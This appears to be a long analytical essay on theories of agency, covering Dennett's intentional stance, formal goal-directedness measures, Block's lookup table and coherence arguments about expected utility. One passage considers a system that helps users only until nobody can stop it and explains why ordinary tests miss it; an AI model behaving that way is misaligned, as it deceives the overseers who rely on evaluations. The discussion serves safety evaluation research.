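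Wyeth's example shows that a theory of ideal learning can lead to a prediction about existing models, once someone adds the claim that training on text brings them near the ideal. The example is weak evidence, as he seems to accept when he calls the connection very loose. A model might also do well by noticing repetition and other common patterns. A harder test would use sequences for which these patterns and the shortest programs lead to different predictions.

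### Is there a tidy theory of bounded agents?

The anonymous commenter had quoted an old argument by Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, against reasoning about intelligence as if it were planetary motion. Ngo had written that sociologists who want to know what makes people happy may get further by trial and observation than by writing increasingly elegant equations. Ngo then commented that he had changed his mind dramatically, and that researchers should treat even sociology and ethics much more like physics.

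*We are confused about agency* (Wyeth, 2026) takes up the same question. Its title is a common saying among agent foundations researchers, who use it to argue for delaying AI development until they have done more mathematics. Wyeth gives about a 65% probability that the saying is wrong. He thinks agency is like life, which biologists explain with some general principles, such as evolution and the limits set by thermodynamics, and many particular mechanisms that no single principle covers. He thinks existing work in economics, statistics and computer science probably contains most of the concepts needed to explain agency about as well as evolution and genetics explain life, or perhaps a little worse.

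One commenter objected that the anomalies and limitations of expected utility theory are clues to a much better theory. Before Einstein, someone could have defended the old concepts of space and time by pointing to the accurate predictions physicists made with them. Wyeth replied that expected utility theory works well for ideal agents. He doubts that there is a comparably clean theory of bounded agents, which have limited time, memory and computing power. Researchers may need different models for different aspects of their behaviour.

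Another argument on the same page is that a theory of agents with a computing limit $b$ should approach the theory of unlimited agents as $b$ grows, just as relativity gives almost the same results as Newton's mechanics at low speeds. Wyeth accepted this requirement but pointed out that it does not show a clean theory of bounded agents exists.

An example supports him. Suppose there are ten options, one worth 100 and the others worth between 0 and 10. One agent has time to examine only five options, chosen at random, and picks the best of those. Another examines all ten but misjudges the value of each by up to 20. The first agent misses the best option half the time. The second always finds it, because its lowest possible estimate of the best option is 80 and its highest possible estimate of any other is 30. If the best two options were worth 100 and 99, the second agent would often confuse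 them. Both agents would always choose the best option if they had unlimited resources, so that shared ideal doesn't tell us which kind of mistake a trained network will make.

The comparison with biology can also count against Wyeth. A commenter said that someone could have made much the same claim about biology before Darwin. Wyeth answered that theories of agency are probably more formal and more unified than biology was in 1800, though he admitted he did not know the history well enough to be sure. The commenter then imagined a biologist who, after Linnaeus had classified the species, announced that biology was no longer confusing. She would not have known that she lacked the theory of evolution, or any idea of how genes regulate one another.

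Neither side had much evidence, and at least one commenter concluded that the two sides had started from different prior beliefs. The question is difficult partly because nobody has agreed on what success would look like. Altair, in a dialogue with a writer called Elizabeth, found it unclear what having a paradigm would mean in a field that is more like mathematics than science. In *Meta-theory of rationality*, Wyeth asks whether a theory that helps people build agents should also be useful for describing agents or for becoming a better one. If it doesn't have to be, expected utility theory could remain the right account of an ideal agent even if researchers describing actual agents replaced it with several other theories.

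Experiments could make this dispute depend less on prior beliefs. If a few measurable quantities, such as how much computation a system uses for each decision, predicted the mistakes of systems with very different designs, that would favour a tidy theory. Needing a separate account for every design would favour Wyeth's view. By Lakatos's test, a proposed replacement for expected utility theory should predict mistakes that nobody has looked for yet, as well as explain the known ones.

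### Predicting the first dangerous systems

Some researchers try to predict how developers will build the first AI systems capable of taking control from humans, rather than choosing between studying ideal agents and studying current models. They want enough detail to work out how attempts to make those systems safe would fail. They expect these systems to be language models with additions such as lasting memory, better planning, and the ability to notice their own mistakes. People can study in advance the problems each addition might cause. For example, a system that keeps learning after release may come to behave differently from the version its developers tested.

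The approach depends on engineering forecasts, which have a mixed record. In 2023, some of its supporters expected language models to soon become useful agents if programmers gave them planning prompts and a searchable memory, as in the AutoGPT system. This did not happen quickly, but they were right that step-by-step reasoning would be an important part of progress. If a forecast about design is badly wrong, much of the safety work that relies on it may be wasted, whereas a general theory of agency would still apply. However, people can discover within a few years that a forecast has failed.

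By 2026, coding agents had simple versions of several of these additions. The software around the language model keeps a list of plans and subgoals, repeats the current goal to the model at intervals, and stores notes. These systems are a problem for Altair's claim that existing models do not show the phenomenon he studies.

The length of task that a system can finish without help is a useful measure, because a longer task gives it more chances to fail. If a system has a 1% chance at each step of making a mistake that it never corrects, it will finish a 100-step task about 37% of the time and a 1,000-step task about once in 23,000 attempts. To finish the longer task half the time, it must cut that chance to about 0.07%. It can do this by making fewer mistakes or by noticing them and returning to the task. Returning to the same goal after a setback is a large part of what people mean by goal-directedness,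 so a system that does this is at least partly an agent.

A system may keep to its task because the goal is in the network's weights, or only because the software repeats the instructions. Task length alone does not distinguish these cases. Researchers could test this by removing the reminders halfway through a task, or by secretly replacing a subgoal on the system's list and checking whether it follows the new list or the original request. The results would bear directly on where to draw the boundary of the agent, which Altair cannot settle by proving theorems alone.

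Altair's own replies also weaken the claim. Showell described agent foundations as reasoning about idealised superintelligent systems. Altair called this a misconception and said he wanted a general theory of agency that could make testable predictions about current and near-future systems. If researchers can test the finished theory on current systems, those systems must already show at least part of the phenomenon.

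His claim is more plausible if he means only agents powerful enough to defeat human attempts to control them. Some behaviour may appear only when a system has a realistic chance of succeeding at it, in which case tests on weaker systems would miss it. Predicting that behaviour requires extrapolation, which is better justified if the theory has already predicted how existing agents' behaviour changes as they become more capable.

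## Is anything an agent if treating it as one predicts it well?

Daniel Dennett makes predictive success the whole test of agency. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) argues that a system has beliefs and desires if we can reliably predict a wide range of its behaviour by assuming that it has them, and that there is nothing more to having them. A researcher who accepts this can test a theory of agency without first settling what an agent is, because she can use the same test to decide whether the system is one.

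### The intentional strategy

Dennett distinguishes three ways to predict what a system will do. From the physical stance, we use its physical make-up and the laws of physics. From the design stance, we ignore the physical details and assume it works as its designers intended. Almost anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring by looking at the outside, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. If somebody fills the clock with liquid helium, it may no longer work as designed, and we have to go back to physics. From the intentional stance, we treat the system as a rational agent with beliefs and desires.

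To use the intentional stance, we first treat the system as rational. We then work out which beliefs it ought to have, given its situation and purpose. These are generally all the truths that are relevant to its interests and that it could have learned from its experience. A false belief needs a special explanation, such as an illusion or a lie. Next we work out which desires it ought to have, which for a person include survival, food and comfort. Finally, we predict that it will act to further its goals given its beliefs. Even a rough prediction can be useful. A chess player usually has many legal moves but only about half a dozen worth considering, so we can rule out most moves even when we can't tell which one she will choose.

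If something is an agent whenever treating it as one predicts it well, then everything seems to be an agent. A lectern, for example, stays where it is, just as it would if it believed it stood at the centre of the civilised world and wanted to remain there. Dennett answers that we already knew the lectern would stay put and chose its beliefs and desires to match, so treating it as an agent gives us no new predictive power. He does allow thermostats a few very simple beliefs, and he thinks there is no point on the scale from thermostats to people at which real belief begins.

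Robert Nozick raised a harder problem. Suppose that Martians could predict everything we do from the movements of particles. They wouldn't need to attribute beliefs and desires to us, so perhaps we are agents only to observers who can't make such predictions. Dennett replies that a Martian who predicts only the movements that occur would miss the fact that many different movements would have had the same effect. A stockbroker can order 500 shares of General Motors with countless different movements of his fingers and vocal cords, and the market will respond to all of them in the same way. How well a stance works is an objective fact, even though we are free to choose which stance to take.

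### Patterns and compression

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) counts such a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than listing the data in full, whether or not anyone has found that description. His examples are grids of 900 dots in which ten black dots alternate with ten white ones along each row, forming five black bars, with some dots changed by random noise. Listing the colour of every dot takes 900 bits. We could instead state the rule and then list the exceptions. With the best possible code, the exceptions take about 73 bits when 1% of the dots are wrong and about 730 bits when 25% are wrong. At 50% they take all 900, so stating the rule doesn't shorten the description.

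He applies the test to agency using the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on or off according to one simple rule about their neighbours. In principle, somebody could arrange trillions of these cells into a computer that plays chess. An observer who knows only the rule can predict the grid perfectly, but she has to calculate every cell through hundreds of thousands of steps. If she recognises the chess player, she can look for its best move and predict which symbols will appear. She will sometimes be wrong, because the program may play badly or stray cells may break the machine, but she does far less work. *A Taxonomy of Agents From The Intentional Stance* (Hallgren, 2026) likewise treats attributions of agency as compression, and uses this to compare the models of agents in different sciences.

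The test allows more than one real pattern in the same data. Dennett imagines Jones and Brown, who attribute somewhat different beliefs to a woman called Ella. They agree about most of what she will do, but Brown predicts that she will kill herself and Jones does not. Each gets some other predictions wrong and attributes the errors to noise. If their records are equally good in the long run, Dennett argues, there is no deeper fact about which beliefs are really hers, even if Brown turns out to be right about her death. Jerry Fodor, who held that beliefs are sentence-like structures in the brain, would look for the answer in those structures. Dennett thinks they may exist, but that the pattern in behaviour is real without them.

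### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn the choice of stance into a calculation. A device, in their terms, is a system that we describe by a rule from inputs to outputs, and an agent is one that we describe by what it is trying to achieve. The observer starts with a probability of 50% for each. After she has seen the outputs $y$ that followed the inputs $x$, Bayes' rule gives

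$$P(\text{agent}\mid x,y)=\frac{M_g(y\mid x)}{M_g(y\mid x)+M_d(y\mid x)}.$$

Here $M_g$ is the probability of those outputs averaged over the agents she is considering, weighted by how plausible she found each one at the start. $M_d$ is the same average over devices.

They tried this on a triangle that moves around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. A device reacts only to the kind of cell in front of it and to its own last move. These inputs have 24 combinations, and a device can respond to each with one of four moves, so there are $4^{24}$ possible rules, or about 280 trillion. An agent wants one of the balloons and takes a best move towards it with probability $1-\varepsilon$. The observer doesn't know the error rate $\varepsilon$, so she averages over all its values. She treats the devices' errors in a similar way.

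A small case shows how the sum works. Suppose the triangle has been moving right along an empty row and makes ten more moves to the right, towards the magenta balloon, while the other three balloons are behind it. If it wants the magenta balloon, each of these moves was the best one, and averaging over the error rate gives

$$\int_0^1 (1-\varepsilon)^{10}\,d\varepsilon=\frac{1}{11}.$$

The magenta balloon is one of four equally likely goals, and the other three add almost nothing, so $M_g$ is about $1/44$. For devices, all ten moves fall under one combination, "empty cell ahead, last move right", and averaging over the possible probabilities of the four moves gives $M_d = 3!\,10!/13! = 1/286$. The triangle therefore has about an 87% probability of being an agent, as would a ball rolling along the row.

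For longer paths, Orseau and colleagues report the negative natural logarithm of each average, and the hypothesis with the lower number predicts the path better. This number is also the length in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits) of the best description under that hypothesis, so the calculation compares compressions much as Dennett's test does.

| Path of the triangle | As a device | As an agent |
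|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The straight path to the magenta balloon is about 940 times more probable under the agent hypothesis than under the device hypothesis. The calculation also attributes the detour to the blue balloon to an agent, because a device would have been unlikely to get there. It gives the random path a 92% probability of coming from a device, although neither hypothesis predicts that path well. Guessing each of the four moves with equal probability would give a log loss of 138.6 nats, which is lower than under either hypothesis. A high probability in this calculation means that one description did better than the other,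 but the better description may still be useless for prediction.

### Measuring goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) compares a goal-seeker's predictions with random guessing instead of with a device's predictions. Its measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness, is how much better the best noisy utility-maximiser predicts behaviour than random guessing does.

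In their simplest example, a mouse smells cheese to its left or right and moves either towards it or away. Getting the cheese has utility 1 and missing it has utility −1. A competent mouse and a clumsy one could both want the cheese, so the measure has to allow for every level of success. At each level it uses the most random policy that succeeds that often, in order to assume as little as possible about the mouse. For a single choice, these policies have the form

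$$\pi_\beta(\text{towards})=\frac{e^{\beta}}{e^{\beta}+e^{-\beta}},$$

where $\beta$ stands for how reliably the mouse acts on its goal. At $\beta=0$ it moves at random, and as $\beta$ grows it approaches the cheese almost every time. The score of the mouse's actual policy $\pi$ is

$$\mathrm{MEG}(\pi)=\max_\beta\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\ln \pi_\beta(D)-\ln\tfrac12\right],$$

where $D$ is the move it makes and $\tfrac12$ is the probability that a random guesser gives to that move.

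Take a mouse that goes towards the cheese 90% of the time. The best prediction of this mouse also uses 90%, which requires $e^{2\beta}=9$, or $\beta\approx1.1$. The score is then

$$0.9\ln 0.9+0.1\ln 0.1+\ln 2\approx-0.325+0.693\approx0.37\text{ nats}.$$

A mouse that moves at random scores 0, one that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19, and one that always does scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options. We can read these scores as evidence. For example, if a mouse goes towards the cheese in nine out of ten choices, this record is about 40 times more probable for a mouse that goes towards the cheese 90% of the time than for one that moves at random.

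A mouse that avoids the cheese 90% of the time also scores 0.37, because $\beta$ can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by arguing that the score measures how unlikely the mouse's record is to be an accident. They add that the score can instead be given a minus sign for policies that do worse than chance. Doubling all the utilities doesn't change the score, because the best $\beta$ halves. For a series of decisions, the maximum score is the sum of the logarithms of the number of options at each decision, so a system can score higher on a long task than on a short one only because there are more decisions to observe.

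They also tested the measure on a small grid with a cliff and a goal square. As they made an ideal policy take more random moves, its score fell towards zero. They then made the task easier by enlarging the goal from one square to as many as four. The score for reaching any of these squares also fell, although the policy was still ideal for that goal, because more policies now did well and doing well was therefore weaker evidence of aiming at the goal. The score stayed high when they used a neural network to find the utility function that best fitted the behaviour. The policy always went to the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal of reaching only those squares predicted its behaviour better.

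### Which goals and which rivals?

Both calculations depend on the hypotheses somebody supplies. In the example of the ten moves to the right, suppose there are 100 balloons instead of four, and all but the magenta one are behind the triangle. The prior probability of the magenta balloon falls from 1/4 to 1/100, and the probability that the triangle is an agent falls from 87% to about a fifth, even though it has made the same ten moves.

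Whether something counts as an agent also depends on which kinds of agent the test allows. Orseau and colleagues had the triangle head for one balloon and turn towards another before reaching it. Encoding the path took 64.5 nats with the triangle treated as a device and 92.1 with it treated as an agent with a single fixed goal. Allowing agents to change goals occasionally reduced the agent figure to 30.3, which changed the classification from device to overwhelmingly agent.

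Enlarging both classes without limit doesn't remove the problem. If devices include every possible computer program, some contain a general-purpose planner and can reproduce what any agent does. The agent hypothesis can then beat the device hypothesis by at most the length of the planner, however long the observer watches. Orseau and colleagues therefore suggest penalising programs that take a long time to run. That is reasonable for an observer with limited computing power, but the result then depends partly on those limits.

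The main choice in using the mouse measure is which variables the goal may concern. If the goal may be about the system's own actions, any system that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the maximum score, because we can say it wants to do exactly what it does. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think there would be little point in scoring a language model on the text it outputs. But if we leave out the variable the system cares about, the score may be misleadingly low. They recommend treating the score as the evidence that the chosen variables provide, so a low score doesn't prove that the system has no goal.

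It is also hard to separate ends from means with their measure. They prove that if a system's actions can affect a later outcome only through an earlier one, the system scores at least as high for the earlier outcome as for the later one. For example, a mouse that wants to be fed next week, and can manage this only by being in the right place tomorrow, will score at least as high for being in that place as for being fed.

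Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that goal-directedness cannot be an objective measure and indicates only how well a formal model fits a system. Some of their counterexamples are weak. In one, the grid has no cheese, so wandering is as good a way to get cheese as any other. In another, a black hole swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. If no action changes the utility, the definition gives every policy a score of zero, which seems right because there is no evidence either way.

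Rajcic and Søgaard's argument about detail is better. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or relief from hunger, and it may want to eat the cheese now or only to secure it. We could refine the goal indefinitely, and a maze with one piece of cheese doesn't distinguish between the versions. Similarly, in CoinRun, the goals of getting the coin and reaching the right-hand end would receive almost the same score on the training levels. They also point out that the mouse model has only one agent. When two mice compete, each one's best move depends on what the other will do, and the calculation soon becomes too large to carry out.

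Dennett could accept most of this. Once we fix the goals and the rival hypotheses, the score is as objective as the length of a message in a given code. But the question "how goal-directed is this system?" is incomplete unless we specify both, so two laboratories that make different choices may report different scores for the same model and both be right.

### The lookup table

In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block argued that behaviour alone cannot show intelligence. He imagined a machine that stores every sensible conversation up to a certain length. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that matches the exchange so far and prints the next line. It talks as well as a person until it runs out of stored conversation, although its programmers did all the thinking in advance.

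Neither formal measure can distinguish a table like this from a system that plans, because both use only inputs and outputs. A two-row table that sends the mouse left when the cheese is on the left and right when the cheese is on the right gets the maximum score of 0.69. Orseau and colleagues accept this kind of result. They say that the intentional stance suits the network that chose moves in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, even when the network only reacts to the current position, because "it wants to win" is far simpler than a list of its weights.

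A defender of the predictive standard can also argue that large tables are impossible in practice. If an opponent has 30 possible moves at each turn and makes 40 moves in a game, a complete table needs about $30^{40}$ rows, or roughly $10^{59}$, more than the number of atoms in the Earth. Dennett argues similarly that a slightly wider range of behaviour can multiply the complexity of the machinery by orders of magnitude. Since the brain is finite, fast and able to go on learning, it must have some compact way of representing the world. Predictive success over a wide enough range of behaviour therefore limits what can be inside the system, even though the standard defines a believer without reference to its internal structure.

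This rules out a complete table in a real neural network, but it doesn't refute Block, whose argument only needs the table to be possible in principle. A real network could still have memorised the common cases and use rough shortcuts for the rest. Such a network may score as well as a planner on familiar problems but behave quite differently on others.

### Does predictability explain anything?

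*Grokking the Intentional Stance*, a 2021 forum post, applies Dennett's view to AI safety. It recommends that researchers stop debating whether future systems will "be agents" and ask how much sense it will make to treat them as agents, given the information available.

A reader of the post objected that agency, defined this way, can't support the argument for AI risk. The argument requires a system to do something new after its release that leads to human extinction. The usual explanation for why it would do this is that it will be an agent with the wrong goal. If "agent" means only that the intentional strategy reliably predicts the system, this explanation amounts to a claim that the strategy will keep working. But we have seen it work only in situations that did not involve human extinction, so we need a reason to trust it when it predicts extinction. The system's agency can't be that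 reason, because it is just the strategy's success. The reader thought the intentional stance was a good account of the human concept of agency, but thought arguments about risk need to rest on something else, such as details of the mechanism, measured trends, or an analysis of what training tends to produce.

One reply is to count a system as an agent only if treating it as one also predicts its behavior out of distribution. The objector accepted this, but a difficulty remains, because we would then need to know how the system works, or how training shaped it, before we could call it an agent.

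Dennett would argue that beliefs and desires do explain behaviour. A sign reading "Free Lunch" in a restaurant window will draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, and changing its meaning will affect the crowd more than changing its colour. If we can change people's behaviour by changing what they believe, then beliefs are causes by an ordinary experimental standard. The same standard applies to CoinRun, where researchers moved the coin and the agent mostly kept going right. This kind of explanation is legitimate, but it covers only the changes that somebody has tried or has good reason to extrapolate to.

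Dennett also asks why the intentional strategy works, and gives two answers for people. The easy one is that evolution designed us to believe and want roughly what we ought to. The hard one would describe the machinery, which he says we don't know. For a trained network, the easy answer is that training rewarded behaviour that served some goal. This explains the strategy's success without having to call the network an agent. However, it justifies the strategy only in situations where the rewarded behaviour serves the supposed goal, and the objection was about situations where it might not.

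### What success in new situations shows

The best reply to the objection is that predicting a system's behaviour well in new and varied situations gives evidence about its mechanism. Suppose a network either represents a goal and works out how to reach it, or has a set of habits that happened to serve that goal in training. We put it in ten new situations, and it pursues the goal in all of them. If a goal-seeker would almost certainly do this and the habits had an even chance of giving the right action each time, the evidence favours the goal-seeker by a factor of $2^{10}$, or about 1,000. Someone who had put the odds at 100 to 1 against a goal-seeker should now put them at about 10 to 1 in favour.

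She has then learned something about the network's internal structure, which gives her a reason to expect the same goal in an eleventh situation without arguing in a circle from its agency. Some theorems make the inference from behaviour to internal structure exact, under conditions that a researcher would have to check.

In Dennett's example, the control unit of a simple thermostat could just as well regulate the water level in a tank or the speed of a train, so its internal states are hardly about temperature at all. If we add an eye that notices shivering people, an ear that can hear complaints, and the ability to shop around for fuel, the same machinery could do fewer and fewer other jobs, until heating a room is practically the only interpretation left.

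The factor of 1,000 assumes that the ten situations are independent tests. If they are ten versions of one puzzle, a system could pass them all with a single lucky habit, so they should count as little more than one test. A test provides no evidence, however often we repeat it, if both hypotheses predict the same action, as "it seeks the coin" and "it goes right" did on the CoinRun levels that Langosco and colleagues used for training.

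The reply is weakest for the behaviour that the objection was about. Suppose one system wants to help its users, and another wants something else and helps them only until nobody can stop it. Both will help in every test in which people could still stop them, so those tests cannot distinguish them. Ten thousand successes would show that the system can recognise what its users want and plan how to provide it, which is true of both. To tell them apart, evaluators would need either a test in which the system wrongly believes it is beyond human control, or evidence from inside the network or from how developers trained it.

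## Does expected utility theory make predictions that can fail?

Expected utility theory is the most widely used theory of agency. Its rules concern preferences between outcomes, so whether an agent breaks them depends on what we count as an outcome. This is why critics who say that people and machines break the rules can be right, and so can critics who say that any behaviour maximises some utility function and therefore nothing could break them.

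### The axioms and the theorem

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published the standard theorem in 1944. It concerns an agent who chooses between lotteries, which are lists of possible outcomes with a probability for each. Its modern form has four axioms.

Completeness requires that, for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity requires that if she likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, she also likes X at least as much as Z. Independence requires that if she prefers X to Y, she also prefers a 30% chance of X to a 30% chance of Y when the other 70% brings the same thing either way. Continuity rules out infinitely good and infinitely bad outcomes. If she prefers X to Y and Y to Z, she must be willing to give up Y for a gamble that yields X with some small risk of Z, and she must prefer Y to a gamble that yields Z with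 some small chance of X.

According to the theorem, an agent satisfies all four axioms if and only if some utility function $U$ represents her preferences, so that she prefers lottery X to lottery Y exactly when

$$\sum_o P_X(o)\,U(o) > \sum_o P_Y(o)\,U(o).$$

Ten outcomes can be combined into infinitely many lotteries, but ten numbers are enough to predict her choice between any two lotteries. The theorem doesn't imply that these numbers exist anywhere inside her, and it doesn't restrict which outcomes can have high numbers.

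Expected utility theory makes predictions that can fail. Suppose an agent who maximizes expected utility prefers £3,000 for certain to an 80% chance of £4,000. If we set the utility of winning nothing at zero, $U(3{,}000) > 0.8\,U(4{,}000)$. Dividing both sides by four gives $0.25\,U(3{,}000) > 0.2\,U(4{,}000)$, so she must also prefer a 25% chance of £3,000 to a 20% chance of £4,000. Many people take the certain money in the first choice and the 20% chance in the second, and no utility function over amounts of money fits both choices.

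A defender of the theory can reply that winning nothing feels worse to someone who has just turned down a guaranteed £3,000. "Nothing" and "nothing, with regret" are then different outcomes, and the two choices no longer conflict. People may well feel this way, but the defender has saved the theory by splitting one outcome into two after seeing the choices, and the axioms don't limit how often she may do that.

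### Paying to go round in circles

An agent that pays 1 unit of money to swap A for B, 1 to swap B for C, and 1 to swap C for A ends each round with the item it started with and 3 fewer units of money. The Arbital entry *Coherence theorems* gives a version by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, in which someone with circular preferences between three Californian cities wastes a lot of money on taxis.

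No utility function over A, B and C fits this agent. If a unit of money is worth 1, the three swaps require

$$u(B)-u(A)>1,\qquad u(C)-u(B)>1,\qquad u(A)-u(C)>1.$$

The left-hand sides add up to 0 and the right-hand sides to 3, so the three cannot all be true.

Now let the utility function count swaps, with each swap worth 2. The agent has a net gain of 1 each time it pays for a swap, so it should continue until its money runs out. It behaves as before, but now it is paying for something it values.

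The two descriptions still make different predictions about a choice the agent has not yet been offered. An agent that values swaps should also pay 1 to swap B back for A, whereas one that prefers B to A should not. If the agent refuses, the function that counts swaps is wrong. A theorist can then revise the function to count only swaps in the direction A to B to C to A, which fits every choice so far. She can make similar revisions whenever a later test contradicts the function.

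Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, made a general version of this argument in 2018. For any policy, we can define a utility function that gives the agent 1 point at every step where it does what the policy would do after the same history, and 0 otherwise. An agent that follows the policy earns every available point, so it maximises this function, unless the policy ends early. A policy that switches the agent off at the third step earns only three points, and the agent could earn more by staying on. To fix this, the function can give no points after the agent first departs from the policy. With this change, even a robot that twitches at random maximises some utility function. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* accepts Shah's point that coherence is consistent with any behaviour.

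A utility function of this kind predicts nothing, because nobody can write it down without already knowing what the agent will do. Its description is also at least as long as a description of the policy, so it fails Dennett's test for a real pattern.

### Inferring rewards from behaviour

Engineers face the same problem when they try to work out what somebody wants from what she does. Inverse reinforcement learning, a method that Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell developed in 2000, searches for a reward function that would make the observed behaviour optimal. A function that gives every state the same reward always qualifies, because it makes every policy optimal. A driver's stopping at red lights is therefore consistent with her valuing nothing at all. To exclude this solution, researchers have to add a requirement of their own, for example that the observed behaviour should beat the alternatives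 by a wide margin.

People also make mistakes. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual way to allow for them, which is the formula from the mouse and cheese example. The probability of choosing option $c$ is proportional to $e^{\beta U(c)}$, where $\beta$ is the person's reliability. Reversing the signs of both $\beta$ and $U$ leaves their product unchanged, so every predicted choice stays the same. A woman who nearly always picks tea over coffee may therefore like tea and choose well, or like coffee and reliably choose what she likes less.

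Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argued in 2018 that we can't choose between such accounts by preferring the simpler one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite this result against attempts to learn people's biases and preferences together. The perverse account of the tea-drinker is hardly more complex than the sensible one, because they differ only by two minus signs. Further observations don't help either, because both accounts make the same prediction about every choice she could make.

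The two accounts predict equally well, but an assistant that believed the second would bring her coffee. This is awkward for anyone who judges theories by their predictions alone.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend assuming that people make sensible use of limited time and computing power. On this assumption, someone who drives to her old house out of habit is saving herself the effort of planning, so the trip is weak evidence of where she wants to live. Choices she makes after long thought are stronger evidence of what she wants. The perverse account looks implausible because it implies that she puts effort into getting what she doesn't want. The assumption may be a good one, but it can't be inferred from behaviour alone.

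### How to give the theory content

The most direct remedy is to fix the outcomes before looking at the behaviour. *A simple toy coherence theorem* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2024) considers an agent that cares only about the state of the world at some final time. Suppose a robot can move between three rooms every hour, and only its room at midnight matters. If it always stays where it is, the first room must be at least as good as the second, because the robot stays in the first when it could have moved to the second. The same reasoning applies in reverse and to every other pair, so all three rooms must be equally good. The robot's behaviour therefore contradicts the claim that the rooms differ in value and it is trying to end the day in the best one.

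Their theorem generalises this. A policy can be optimal only for uniform values if and only if its inconsistent choices link all the final states together. If the theorist may also add rewards for what happens along the way, such as the robot saving its battery, every policy is again optimal for some choice of rewards. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that coherence is most informative about agents that are steering towards something far in the future. Their proof assumes that the agent knows the current state and that each action's result is certain, but they expect the main idea to hold without these assumptions.

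A theorist can also prefer simple utility functions. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of a person who buys ten apples and then two oranges. She may value apples more than oranges, or she may have a utility of 1 for exactly this sequence of purchases and 0 for any other. Only the first account helps predict what she will buy on her next visit to the shop. A preference for simplicity rules out the second account because it has to list her purchases, but it did not rule out the bad account of the tea-drinker, which was short.

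Facts about training can also help us judge what a system values, which the axioms alone don't settle. Suppose developers give a network 10 points for reaching a target and take away 1 point for each step. A network that goes round a three-step loop before reaching the target loses 3 points, so training will tend to remove the loop. This gives us reason to doubt that the finished network values loops, even though some utility function that values them would fit its behavior. If the developers had instead given a trading program a commission on every swap, the obvious explanation for its swaps would be that it likes making them.

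### Do capable agents have to be coherent?

We can predict little about outcomes from the popular argument that advanced AI systems will maximise expected utility because any other agent can be exploited. Many writers add that such systems would therefore pursue goals, seek resources and resist being switched off.

Shah objects to the last step because the twitching robot also maximises expected utility, yet has no goal in the ordinary sense. The argument needs a further premise, that the AI will care about what happens in the world. Shah finds this premise plausible, but thinks the reasons for it have nothing to do with coherence.

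Fernandez, in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, calls this objection technically sound but thinks it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues that coherence arguments imply a pressure towards goal-directedness rather than goal-directedness itself. This claim is weaker and easier to test, since it implies that systems should become more goal-directed over time where the pressure acts on them.

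In *There are no coherence theorems*, Elliott Thornley rejects the first step because none of the usual theorems establishes it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem isn't about losses. The Dutch book arguments show that an agent can lose money for certain if its degrees of belief break the laws of probability, but they don't constrain its preferences. The complete class theorem, which concerns policies that no other policy beats, assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

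Thornley mainly objects to completeness. Suppose an agent choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album prefers neither. If she were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make her prefer the egg and the dollar to the album. If she still prefers neither, she has a preferential gap, and her preferences are incomplete.

Call the egg with a dollar A, the album B, and the egg alone A−. She prefers A to A−, but has no preference between B and either of them. Someone could exploit her if she were willing to swap A for B and then B for A−, which would leave her a dollar poorer. Thornley points out that she can refuse the second swap by following the rule of never choosing an option that is worse than one she has already turned down. She has turned down A, so she refuses A−. He argues that this rule protects her against every trick of this kind and never requires her to act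 against her preferences, provided that her strict preferences are transitive, she knows which trades are coming, and she can work out what she would do later.

Shah replied with a small theorem. Suppose an agent has a price for every possible swap, positive if it would pay and negative if it would have to be paid. If nobody can profit by taking it round a loop of swaps, and it would pay to move from a first state to a second and from the second to a third, then it must demand payment to go from the third back to the first. The swapping agent pays for that last step, so it is exploitable. Thornley accepted the theorem but answered that it only rules out cycles and doesn't show that the agent maximises expected utility. As Shah himself noted, it also assumes completeness by giving every swap a price. They ended up agreeing on most of the mathematics but not on whether earlier writers had made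 a serious mistake.

Thornley's and Shah's claims only appear to conflict, because they mean different things by an outcome. Thornley says that no utility function can represent an agent with incomplete preferences, taking the outcomes to be the egg and the album. Shah's construction can fit a utility function to any policy, including hers, because its outcomes are entire histories. These include what she turned down earlier, so refusing A− after giving up A can have a high utility of its own.

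If we keep to Thornley's outcomes, completeness yields a testable prediction. Suppose we offer a system the egg or the album many times, then add a dollar to the egg. An indifferent system should now always take the egg, while one with a preferential gap may still choose either. Noise makes the test harder. Under the exponential formula, a dollar that adds 0.02 to $\beta U$ raises the chance of choosing the egg from 50% to only 50.5%, and detecting the change would take tens of thousands of choices. Adding $100 raises it to 88%. An evaluator should therefore try a range of sums and see whether the choices shift gradually or stay the same up to some threshold. Researchers who fit utility functions to the choices of language models have to fix the outcomes in a similar way.

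### People as utility maximisers

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call the assumption that people maximise utility wildly successful, since it is the foundation of modern economics, but they think it describes people badly. People settle for options that are good enough, and their choices change with the wording of a question. These deviations are systematic, so adding random noise to the model doesn't account for them. Some utility functions would also require people to solve problems that no known method can solve quickly. For example, the utility of a road network might depend on whether a route under a certain length can pass through every town.

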